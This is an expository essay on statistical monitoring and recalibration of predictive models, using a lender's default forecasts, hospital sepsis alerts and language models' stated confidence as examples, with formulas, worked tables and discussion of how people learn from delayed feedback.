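When a label needs an expert, the lender may be able to learn more from a small sample. It sends 6,000 refusal letters a year and wants to know what share are misleading. A language model can grade all of them but makes mistakes, while experts can grade only 300. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining the two sets of grades.

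The lender picks 300 of its 6,000 letters at random for the experts to review, and the language model grades all 6,000. Among the 300, the model flags 18 letters (6%) as misleading, while the experts find 30 (10%), so the model's figure is four percentage points too low. The model flags 7% of the other 5,700 letters, and adding the four points gives an estimate of 11%.

In symbols, let $f$ be the machine's grade and $Y$ the expert's, each 1 for a misleading letter and 0 otherwise. With $n$ letters graded by both and $N$ graded only by the machine,

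$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - Y_i) = 0.07 - (0.06 - 0.10) = 0.11 .$$

The experts' grades alone would have given an estimate of 10%. The combined estimate is higher because the machine flagged a smaller share of letters in the experts' sample than in the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too few misleading letters.

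The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the machine's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its grades. With experts alone, it would be $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2_Y/n}$. When $N$ is large, the method saves expert labels only if the machine's errors vary less than the true grades do. The table compares two graders on the 300 letters.

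| Grader | Misleading letters caught | False flags | Margin of error, percentage points | Expert grades needed for the same margin without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | ±3.4 | 300 |
| Weak | 12 of 30 | 6 | ±3.2 | 330 |
| Strong | 27 of 30 | 3 | ±1.8 | 1,090 |

The weak grader in the worked example saves the lender only 30 expert grades. A worse grader, one that flagged one letter in ten at random, would widen the margin to ±4.9 points, and the lender would do better to ignore it.

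*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the estimate depends on the machine. In the notation above, the version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - \lambda f_i) .$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses the experts alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For the weak grader, a value of about 0.6 reduces the margin to ±3.0 points. For a grader that flags at random, the best value is about 0.

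A consistent bias does no harm because the correction removes it. A machine that scored every letter one point too high would be as useful as a perfect grader. But the letters the experts grade must be a random sample of the letters the machine grades, and the lender must not have used them to train or adjust the machine. If experts graded only letters that drew complaints, the correction would be wrong for all the others. And if the experts misjudge some letters, their errors will carry over into the estimate.

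The method doesn't help with the lender's 4% default forecast. Every loan has the same forecast, so the margin of error doesn't change. Last year's defaults also can't safely be used to correct this year's forecasts if the relation between forecasts and defaults has changed.

### Looking every month without raising false alarms

The figure of 850 loans assumes that the lender tests only once. If it tests a fresh set of loans every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the forecast is perfect. If it instead retests all the loans collected so far, the chance is lower but still reaches about 19% after ten tests. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, explain that the usual correction, which divides the 5% among all the tests, can leave each test with very little power to detect a real error in the forecast. With twelve tests,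 the lender would need about 1,450 loans for each one instead of 850.

A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, is better suited to the job. Each month the lender asks how much better a 6% default rate explains the results than a 4% rate does. If $d_t$ of the $n_t$ loans maturing in month $t$ defaulted, the likelihood ratio is

$$L_t = \left(\frac{0.06}{0.04}\right)^{d_t}\left(\frac{0.94}{0.96}\right)^{n_t-d_t} .$$

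A value above 1 favours 6%. The chart adds up the logarithms of these ratios but never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln L_t) .$$

The return to zero keeps a long run of good months from hiding a later deterioration. A second method multiplies the ratios together, starting from 1. The table shows both methods for a branch where 150 loans mature each month.

| Month | Defaults | Likelihood ratio | Cumulative sum | Running product |
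|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.03 | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 11 | 4.64 | 3.58 | 9.07 |

If the branch sets the chart's threshold at 3, the alarm goes off in month 7. At that threshold, a branch whose forecasts were right would wait at least 20 months on average for a false alarm. A false alarm would still come eventually, so the chart suits a lender that can investigate alarms cheaply.

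The running product gives a stronger guarantee. If the forecast is right, the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with a dollar and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The branch can therefore check every month, stop whenever it likes and raise the alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5%. The drawback is a slower alarm. By month 7 the product has reached only 9, because the good early months lowered it, and another month with ten defaults would take it to 27.

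*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies these ideas to US mortgages, where the event is early repayment. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance and a model's forecasts all become too low, though the model may still be right about which borrowers are most likely to refinance. Xu separates the two problems by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and testing only the model's predictions of which loans were repaid.

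Starting from January 2016, the test of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The test for a serious weakening of the link between scores and repayment raised no alarm for either model up to August 2025. This pattern favours adjusting the forecasts over replacing the model. However, a more sensitive rule for detecting any change in the link signalled a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018.

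Xu also simulated the models' monthly AUROC as if that link had never changed. For the retrained model, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variance between months from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%). Most of the movement in AUROC that a manager would have seen on a dashboard therefore came from chance and changes in the mix of loans.

Sequential tests can use machine grades too. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) tracked the errors of a model that predicts forest types, using occasional true labels and a second model that estimated the first one's errors. Using both detected excessive error much faster than using the labels alone, with few false alarms. But no test can use labels that haven't arrived. Mortgage companies learn each month which borrowers repaid early, while the lender's alarm in month 7 would be about loans it made a year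 earlier.

### Formal tests for medical AI

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They propose tests for models that predict diagnoses or risks and leave language models for later work.

| What the hospital wants to know | What it compares | Needs new ground truth? |
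|---|---|---|
| Have the patients changed? | Patient data before and after deployment | No |
| Is the disease more or less common? | Share of patients who have it | Yes |
| Do the same signs now mean something different? | Patient data and diagnoses together | Yes |
| Has performance fallen by more than an agreed margin? | Performance before and after | Yes |
| Is performance below a fixed minimum? | Current performance and the minimum | Yes |
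| Have errors shifted to other kinds of patient? | Patient data and whether each prediction was right | Yes |

The last test can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in an average, such as a model that has improved for younger patients and worsened for older ones. The hospital would first test for changes in the data, then check whether any change had affected performance. If it had, the hospital would look for the patients most affected and collect more labels from them.

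For the fall in performance, Dolin and colleagues write $M_{t_0}$ for performance before deployment, $M_{t_1}$ for performance afterwards and $\tau$ for the largest acceptable drop. The test starts from the assumption that

$$M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau$$

and raises an alarm only when the data contradict it. They suggest that this is particularly useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but the absence of an alarm doesn't demonstrate that. Suppose a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, the hospital accepts a drop of five points, and it has 50 new labels. Even if it knows the original 90% exactly, a one-sided test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only about 19% of the time. To show that a model is still good enough, the hospital should start from the opposite assumption, that performance has fallen too far, and require the data to disprove it.

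Comparing two samples also takes more labels than comparing one sample with a fixed forecast. To detect a rise in defaults from 4% to 6% between two periods, the lender would need about 1,860 loans from each period, rather than the 850 in total needed with a fixed forecast. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are scarce and that tests lose power when each patient's record contains many variables, and they present both as open problems.

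One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose which cases to label as the test proceeds. Li, Kadambi and colleagues (2023) developed such a method in *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing*. A classifier selects the cases likely to be most informative, and the test stops once there is strong enough evidence of a difference between the groups. In one simulation with two slightly different groups, the method needed 109 labels on average, compared with 451 with random selection. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

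A hospital may not get the same saving. In Li and colleagues' problem, the expensive label is the group a case belongs to, such as whether a patient has the protein build-up associated with Alzheimer's disease. A hospital that compares this year with last year knows each case's group from its date but lacks the correct diagnosis. The cases the classifier picks are also unrepresentative, so they can show that two groups differ but can't directly give the model's error rate.

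A hospital could instead let its model keep learning from new cases, but Dolin and colleagues object that this takes frequent labels, makes regulators assess a model that keeps changing, and may lead the model to fit random fluctuations. When cases are independent, the cumulative-sum chart has a known lower limit on its average time to a false alarm, so Dolin and colleagues undersell it by classing control charts as heuristics. Their own tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, which is not true of patients who catch the same infection on one ward.

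Dolin and colleagues also suggest labelling the cases on which the model is least certain, because models often do badly on them. This would find errors quickly, but it would miss errors that the model had started making with high confidence. A hospital could use half its labels on uncertain cases and choose the rest at random from the remaining cases, then weight the results as the lender weighted its telephone calls.

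## Correcting the system's stated confidence

Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues thought nobody had evaluated it adequately. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores, which were updated every 15 minutes, with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

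Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, and was poorly calibrated. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two used different definitions of sepsis as ground truth. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

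Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the same score meant different things in the two systems.

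The scores also look like percentages without being probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at a Massachusetts hospital group and noted that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. They measured calibration error, usually abbreviated ECE, which is the average gap between forecast and observed rate over bands of cases:

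$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_k - \bar y_k\rvert .$$

The lowest ECE was 0.05, under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. Only 2.9% of visits met that definition, so forecasting zero for every patient would have given a lower ECE, 0.029.

A hospital can recalibrate such scores without changing the model, but doing so won't improve a low AUROC. Recalibrating the original sepsis model would have given doctors more accurate percentages without ranking any septic patient higher.

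### Shifting every forecast

The correction that needs least data adds one number to every forecast. It works on the log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and turns a forecast $p$ into a corrected forecast $p'$:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \text{logit}(p) + b .$$

Medical statisticians call this recalibration in the large. As *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes it, they hold the original model's output fixed and estimate only $b$ from the new outcomes. The lender's system forecast 4% and 6% of the borrowers defaulted, so

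$$b = \text{logit}(0.06) - \text{logit}(0.04) = -2.75 + 3.18 = 0.43 .$$

Adding 0.43 to the log-odds of default multiplies the odds by about 1.53. A forecast of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The correction raises these to 0.170, a probability of 14.5%. It raises a 70% forecast to 78%. Multiplying the probabilities by 1.5 would be simpler, but it would turn 70% into 105%.

A single adjustment can correct the forecasts for several groups if the model's error is similar in each. The alternative system forecast 2% for its safer group and 8% for its riskier one, where the true rates were 3% and 12%. Adding 0.44 to the log-odds of each forecast gives 3.1% and 11.9%, which is close enough for practical purposes.

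The 14.5% estimate is less certain than the 6% estimate. The lender observed defaults among approved borrowers with a 4% forecast, but it is assuming that the system makes the same error, in log-odds, for applicants with a 10% forecast. Only outcomes from higher-risk borrowers can test that assumption, and most of those outcomes have to come from the random approvals.

### What happens to the approval threshold

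Under the lender's policy, the system suggests refusing any applicant whose forecast is above 10%. After the shift, a forecast that used to be 6.8% becomes 10%. If the lender leaves the threshold alone, the system will start suggesting refusal for everyone who used to score between 6.8% and 10%, though none of them has become riskier. If the lender raises the threshold to 14.5%, the suggestions stay the same and only the displayed percentages change.

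The right choice depends on where the 10% came from. Suppose a default costs \$5,000 and a repaid loan earns $m$ dollars. A loan is worth making when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, $(1-p)\,m > 5000\,p$, so the break-even threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{m}{m+5000} .$$

If a repaid loan earns \$556, the threshold is 10%. A lender that calculated its threshold this way meant a true 10% risk of default, and it has been approving loans that lose money on average. It should keep the threshold and refuse more people. A lender that picked 10% because it produced as many loans as it could fund should move its threshold to 14.5%, because neither the ranking of applicants nor its budget has changed. A hospital that sets its sepsis threshold by how many alerts its nurses can answer is in the same position as the second lender.

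### Rescaling, isotonic regression and refitting

A shift does nothing for a model whose average is right but whose forecasts are too extreme. Suppose a system forecasts 2% for 1,000 loans and 14% for 500, making 90 expected defaults, and 90 occur. But 40 of them are in the safer group and 50 in the riskier one, so the true rates are 4% and 10%. Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, adds a slope to the shift:

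$$\text{logit}(p') = a\,\text{logit}(p) + b .$$

Here $a = 0.47$ and $b = -1.34$ reproduce 4% and 10%. A slope below 1 pulls the forecasts closer together. Models that have learned accidental patterns in their training data often need this correction because they exaggerate the differences between cases.

Temperature scaling, which is common for neural networks, has a slope but no shift:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T} .$$

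A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every forecast towards 50%, but no temperature can move a forecast past 50%. Temperature scaling therefore can't fully correct a model that is always confident and usually wrong, because its confidence should be below 50%. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested 11 small language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.262, because the corrected confidence stayed near 50%. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

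Platt scaling still assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale describes the error. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower risk. Suppose three groups of 500 loans have forecast default rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, and actual rates of 3%, 7% and 5%. The last two actual rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges those groups and gives both their joint rate of 6%. It can correct almost any pattern of error in which the actual risk rises with the forecast, but it needs enough cases all along the scale, and merging removes distinctions between forecasts. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of different confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3.

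The best correction method for language models differs between studies. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error most. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling beat isotonic regression on all four combinations of model and question set. A cruder method, which replaces each band's forecasts with the rate observed in that band, made calibration worse on one of the four, raising ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. A flexible correction can fit chance variation in its sample, so the lender should always test a correction on cases outside that sample.

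To improve the ranking itself, the lender has to refit the model by estimating a new weight for each input. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied three updates to a model that predicts complications after lung surgery:

| | Original | Shift | Shift and slope | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
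| Weight on age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Weight on open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Weight on kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The shift roughly halves every patient's odds, and the slope multiplies every weight by about 1.34. Refitting changed the weights drastically and reversed the sign of the one for open-chest surgery, but the AUROC hardly rose. Its 95% interval runs from 0.644 to 0.762. Some of the new weights may be noise. I would hesitate to replace a model on that evidence when a shift had already fixed its calibration.

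Adding a predictor can improve forecasts more than re-estimating a model's weights. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested each step of updating a model of early-pregnancy outcomes on later patients. The model's Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.165 after shifting the forecasts, to 0.158 after also rescaling them, and to 0.157 after refitting. Adding a hormone measurement as a predictor lowered it to 0.150. A formal test favoured refitting over the simpler corrections, but shifting and rescaling achieved nearly all of the same improvement.

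### Adjusting after each outcome

The lender could also update its correction whenever a loan reaches its judging date, without waiting for a formal review. After each outcome $y$, it would move the shift by a small step $\eta$:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(y - p') .$$

With a corrected forecast of 4%, a default raises $b$ by $0.96\eta$ and a repayment lowers it by $0.04\eta$. These movements cancel out if 4% of borrowers default. If 6% do, $b$ drifts upwards until the forecasts rise to match. A larger $\eta$ corrects the forecasts faster but makes them fluctuate more with chance variation in defaults.

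Adaptive conformal inference applies the same idea to ranges. Suppose the lender forecasts each month's defaults as a range, such as 45 to 75, that should contain the true number 90% of the time. The method widens later ranges after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when each result arrives $\tau$ steps late. With a target miss rate $\alpha$, a current setting $\alpha_t$ and a step size $\gamma$, the rule is

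$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the setting from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next range in that sequence. A success raises it to 10.5%.

A twelve-month delay splits the lender's monthly forecasts into twelve separate sequences. The result for March 2026's loans adjusts the setting for March 2027's loans, and has no effect on April's. El Halabi and Brandt prove that the average miss rate still approaches the target, whatever the data look like. If every sequence starts at $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is below one half, their limit on the difference after $T$ forecasts becomes

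$$\left|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\tau}{T}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma} + 1\right) .$$

For the lender's settings, the bracket is 19, so the method must run for 380 times the delay to guarantee a miss rate within five percentage points of the target. That is about eight days for someone forecasting electricity demand 30 minutes ahead, and 380 years for the lender. This is a worst-case limit, and the ranges might perform well much sooner, but the lender can't rely on the guarantee.

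The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. Several years without a miss could offset a recession in which the ranges failed every month. El Halabi and Brandt derive a limit for performance at a single moment, but it gets looser the more conditions change during the delay. They suggest comparing the delay with the "memory" of the forecast errors, the time it takes for their correlation to fall to about 37%. If the lender's errors had a memory of six months and followed the simplest pattern they study, only about 14% of the correlation would remain after twelve months, and the latest result would be of little use in judging the loans the lender is making now.

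In the simulations, this ratio explained performance well for the simplest pattern and less well for others. The method also assumes that every outcome eventually arrives, which is not true of refused applicants.

### How language models' confidence compares with their accuracy

A language model can state a percentage confidence in its answer, but the percentage may not match its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right.

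The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, which the average hides. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was close. When guesses had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6% according to official life tables. Across the whole test, confidence was much closer to the actual score for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for ordinary chat models.

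Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested had worse Brier scores than random guessing among four answers with a constant stated confidence of 25%. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one, but was slightly worse at its high one, at 0.121. Newer models have since been released, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% confidence and 82% accuracy suggest that they still need checking.

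### Mapping the confidence of a model the buyer can't retrain

A company that buys access to a language model usually can't change its weights or see its internal probabilities. It can still record the stated confidence, check a sample of answers and work out what each level of confidence has been worth. Suppose the lender uses such a model to judge whether applicants' stated incomes are true, and calls the employers of 500 randomly chosen applicants:

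| Stated confidence | Answers checked | Right | Observed accuracy | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 33 | 66% | 66% |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 72% |
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 79% |
| 99% | 100 | 92 | 92% | 92% |

The lender can now have its software replace "99%" with "92%" before an officer sees it. The 92% is based on only 100 answers, so the true accuracy could be from about 85% to 96%. Platt scaling would smooth the figures by fitting two parameters to all 500 answers.

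*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites research by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled examples restored most of a model's calibration. That result is more plausible for common errors than for rare events, because 50 of the lender's loans would contain about three defaults.

A calibration map can't help much if the model states nearly the same confidence every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.509 for telling right answers from wrong ones. A perfect map would change almost every stated confidence to roughly 89%, which is well calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to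 check.

The buyer can then use other signals, such as the length of the answer. *Pinocchio* (2026) includes a correction that combines length with stated confidence and needs only the text. The buyer can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes this as better calibrated, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

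Shen also tried using a model's confidence to decide which of its answers could skip human review. The rule had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 20% among the answers it let through. With 200 labelled questions per task, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task qualified. None qualified at a 10% limit. The best model's error rate on the science questions turned out to be 8.1%, but 200 labels were too few to show with 95% confidence that it was within the limit.

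Each map works for one model doing one kind of work. The temperature that best corrected Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions, so a map from one set would have failed on the other. Even a change in capitalization can matter. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a map on ordinary text and then put the same text in capitals. The model's average ECE on the capitals was 0.260 without a map, 0.169 with the old map and 0.116 with a new one. The lender should therefore refit its map if applicants start sending photographs of payslips instead of digital files.

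### Replacing a model before its outcomes arrive

Suppose the lender replaces default model 2.3 with model 3.0 on 1 September 2026. The loan from 3 March will reach its judging date the following March, when its outcome will be evidence about a model the lender no longer uses. The lender shouldn't apply the old correction to the new model. If model 3.0 has already learned the higher default rate and correctly forecasts 6%, adding the old correction of 0.43 to the log-odds would raise the forecast to 8.9%.

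The lender can test model 3.0 more quickly by running saved applications through it and comparing its forecasts with the known outcomes. The lender then tests both models on the same borrowers, so differences between two groups of borrowers can't distort the comparison. This works only if the lender saved each file as it stood when the original decision was made.

Model 3.0's training data may also have included the outcomes of the loans in the test, in which case good forecasts would show only that it had memorized them. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by training the sepsis model on visits from January to May 2023 and testing it on visits from March to August 2024.

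The lender can do the same by keeping every loan made since September 2025 out of the training data. Loans from that September mature in September 2026, so the lender can run its first clean test of model 3.0, on about 1,500 loans, within a month of launch rather than after a year. It has to exclude those loans entirely, because most of their defaults will have appeared in the ledger before training ends.

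Buyers of language models usually can't inspect the training data, so their best protection is a set of private cases that has never been on the internet and that the vendor has no right to train on. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their 200 questions private for this reason. A buyer can rerun its private cases whenever the vendor changes the model, and fit a new map from the results. An upgrade doesn't guarantee better calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's older 2.5 models and had the worst Brier score in their study, 0.367.

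Another limit is that replay can test the new forecasts but not the decisions officers will make with them, because the old outcomes followed from decisions people made with the old model. The lender has no outcomes for applicants its officers refused, even those model 3.0 would have approved. An officer who had seen 9% instead of model 2.3's 5% might have asked for another payslip, offered a smaller loan or charged more interest.

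Running two versions side by side on new cases prevents memorised outcomes from affecting the comparison, but people's responses to the alerts still can. When the four health systems switched to the second sepsis model, they kept the original running silently. The new version did better at all four. But doctors could see only the new version's alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated its measured accuracy. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which is some reassurance. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

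## Correcting people's confidence

By the time the lender corrects its default model, its officers have used the old forecasts for a year or more. They have formed opinions about when to trust the system and how well they judge borrowers themselves. Correcting the forecasts changes neither opinion, so the officers need feedback too. The type of feedback determines what it can correct.

| Feedback | Example | What it can correct |
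|---|---|---|
| Outcome of one case | "The borrower you approved last March has defaulted." | Mistakes of fact, such as trusting a forged payslip. It hardly tests a probability. |
| Summary of calibration | "You expected 42 defaults and there were 72." | The officer's self-confidence or, if the summary covers the system's forecasts, overall trust in the system |
| Account of where the system fails | "The forecasts are too low for self-employed borrowers." | Trust in the system on particular kinds of case |

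People who know only that an adviser is right 80% of the time can't tell which fifth of its advice is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that participants made an error by following an adviser that was usually reliable.

People's confidence in their own judgement has to be corrected with their own record. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) compared "performance feedback" on a person's past judgements with "environmental feedback" on the task. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence. A talk on what makes borrowers default might help a loan officer tell good risks from bad ones, but it would not show how far the officer's 5% estimates of default risk are from the actual default rate.

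### Calibration training and how far it carries over

The classic attempt to train people is *Training for calibration* by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). Participants in the first experiment made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback on their calibration every time. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The two experiments together trained just 24 people, on general-knowledge questions.

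People may learn this fast because they already sense fairly well which of their answers are safer, but state the wrong confidence level. Someone who learns that their "90%" answers were right 75% of the time can start saying 75%. A calibration map corrects a language model's confidence in the same way, but here the person makes the correction themselves. The lender could instead convert each officer's estimates in software before using them. It shouldn't do both, because that would correct the same error twice.

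Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the training carried over poorly, with modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. This fits the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, which says that overconfidence depends partly on the type of judgement and on how the questioner asks for it. Training a loan officer to be less confident about general knowledge may therefore not change how confident they are about borrowers.

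People can be well calibrated in their own work. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler described weather forecasters' excellent calibration in 1984, and other studies have found the same among experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors. All of these people make many similar judgements and promptly learn the results. That suggests feedback matters, but this research didn't assign feedback at random, and people who judge badly may give up betting.

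The geopolitical forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s provide better evidence on training, because they compared trained forecasters with untrained ones. A tutorial lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Practice also helped, largely independently of the tutorial. Participants often waited weeks or months to learn the outcome, so the tournaments resemble lending more than quizzes do. But the tutorial taught general methods and had little to do with forecasters' own past errors, so its success doesn't show that reviewing old decisions works. Some of the improvement in Brier scores may also have come from better discrimination, not better calibration.

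The lender could shorten the delay by training officers on old files. It has saved each application as it stood on the day, so an officer could estimate the chance of default for 200 loans that a colleague handled last year and see a summary the same afternoon. Fifty answers are enough to show that an officer is right only 75% of the time when they say "90%", but defaults are so rare that telling a 4% default rate from a 6% one takes about 850 loans, far more than 200. Old files are therefore more useful for practising judgements with a clear answer and frequent mistakes, such as whether an applicant's stated income is true. Because training carries over poorly from one task to another, the lender would still have to check whether practice on incomes improves estimates of default.

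### Blaming the wrong step

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each played six games. They saw a running score throughout and a final score at the end, but neither showed which decision had caused a good or bad result.

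The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as enemy aircraft arrived, so the useful lesson of a bad game was often to overrule it. But after a bad game, many players who had attacked early attacked later in the next one without changing their defence, although the timing of the attack had much less effect on the score. After a good game, players who had attacked early mostly did so again.

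Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. They suggest that players connected losing with too little defence and held aircraft back from the attack because that was the easiest remedy. This reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They analysed only 26 of the 30 people they recruited. They inferred blame from what players changed, without analysing the questionnaires in which players rated their trust in each adviser, and their "best" strategy is the one that scored best in these games. Some games were also harder than others. Above all, no group learned the effect of each decision immediately, so the study can't show that the delay caused the mistake.

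The problem is harder for the lender's officers, who learn the outcome a year later, after handling over a thousand other applications. Suppose the borrower from 3 March 2026 defaults. The officer had approved her after estimating her risk of default at 7%, against the system's 11%, because of her employer's letter. If the officer hears only that she defaulted, they may decide to stop overruling the system, or to stop lending to people returning from parental leave.

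The officer therefore needs to see the original record beside the outcome, and the review has to trace the steps between them. If the employer's letter was forged, the evidence check failed. If the letter was genuine and the borrower lost her job in October, perhaps nothing failed, because a 7% risk comes true about one time in 14. A single file can show whether the letter was genuine or whether the officer followed the policy, but to judge whether 11% or 7% was the better estimate, the lender has to compare both sets of estimates with the defaults among all the loans officers approved for the same reason.

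### Losing trust after a mistake

People may also draw too strong a conclusion from an error. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, and then chose which of the two would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

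That seems to conflict with the finding by Jones and colleagues that participants trusted an AI more than a human from the start. The two findings are compatible if people expect more of a machine and so judge its errors more harshly. Either way, a review that sends officers a list of the system's failures without counting its successes could lead them to stop relying on a system that forecasts better than they do.

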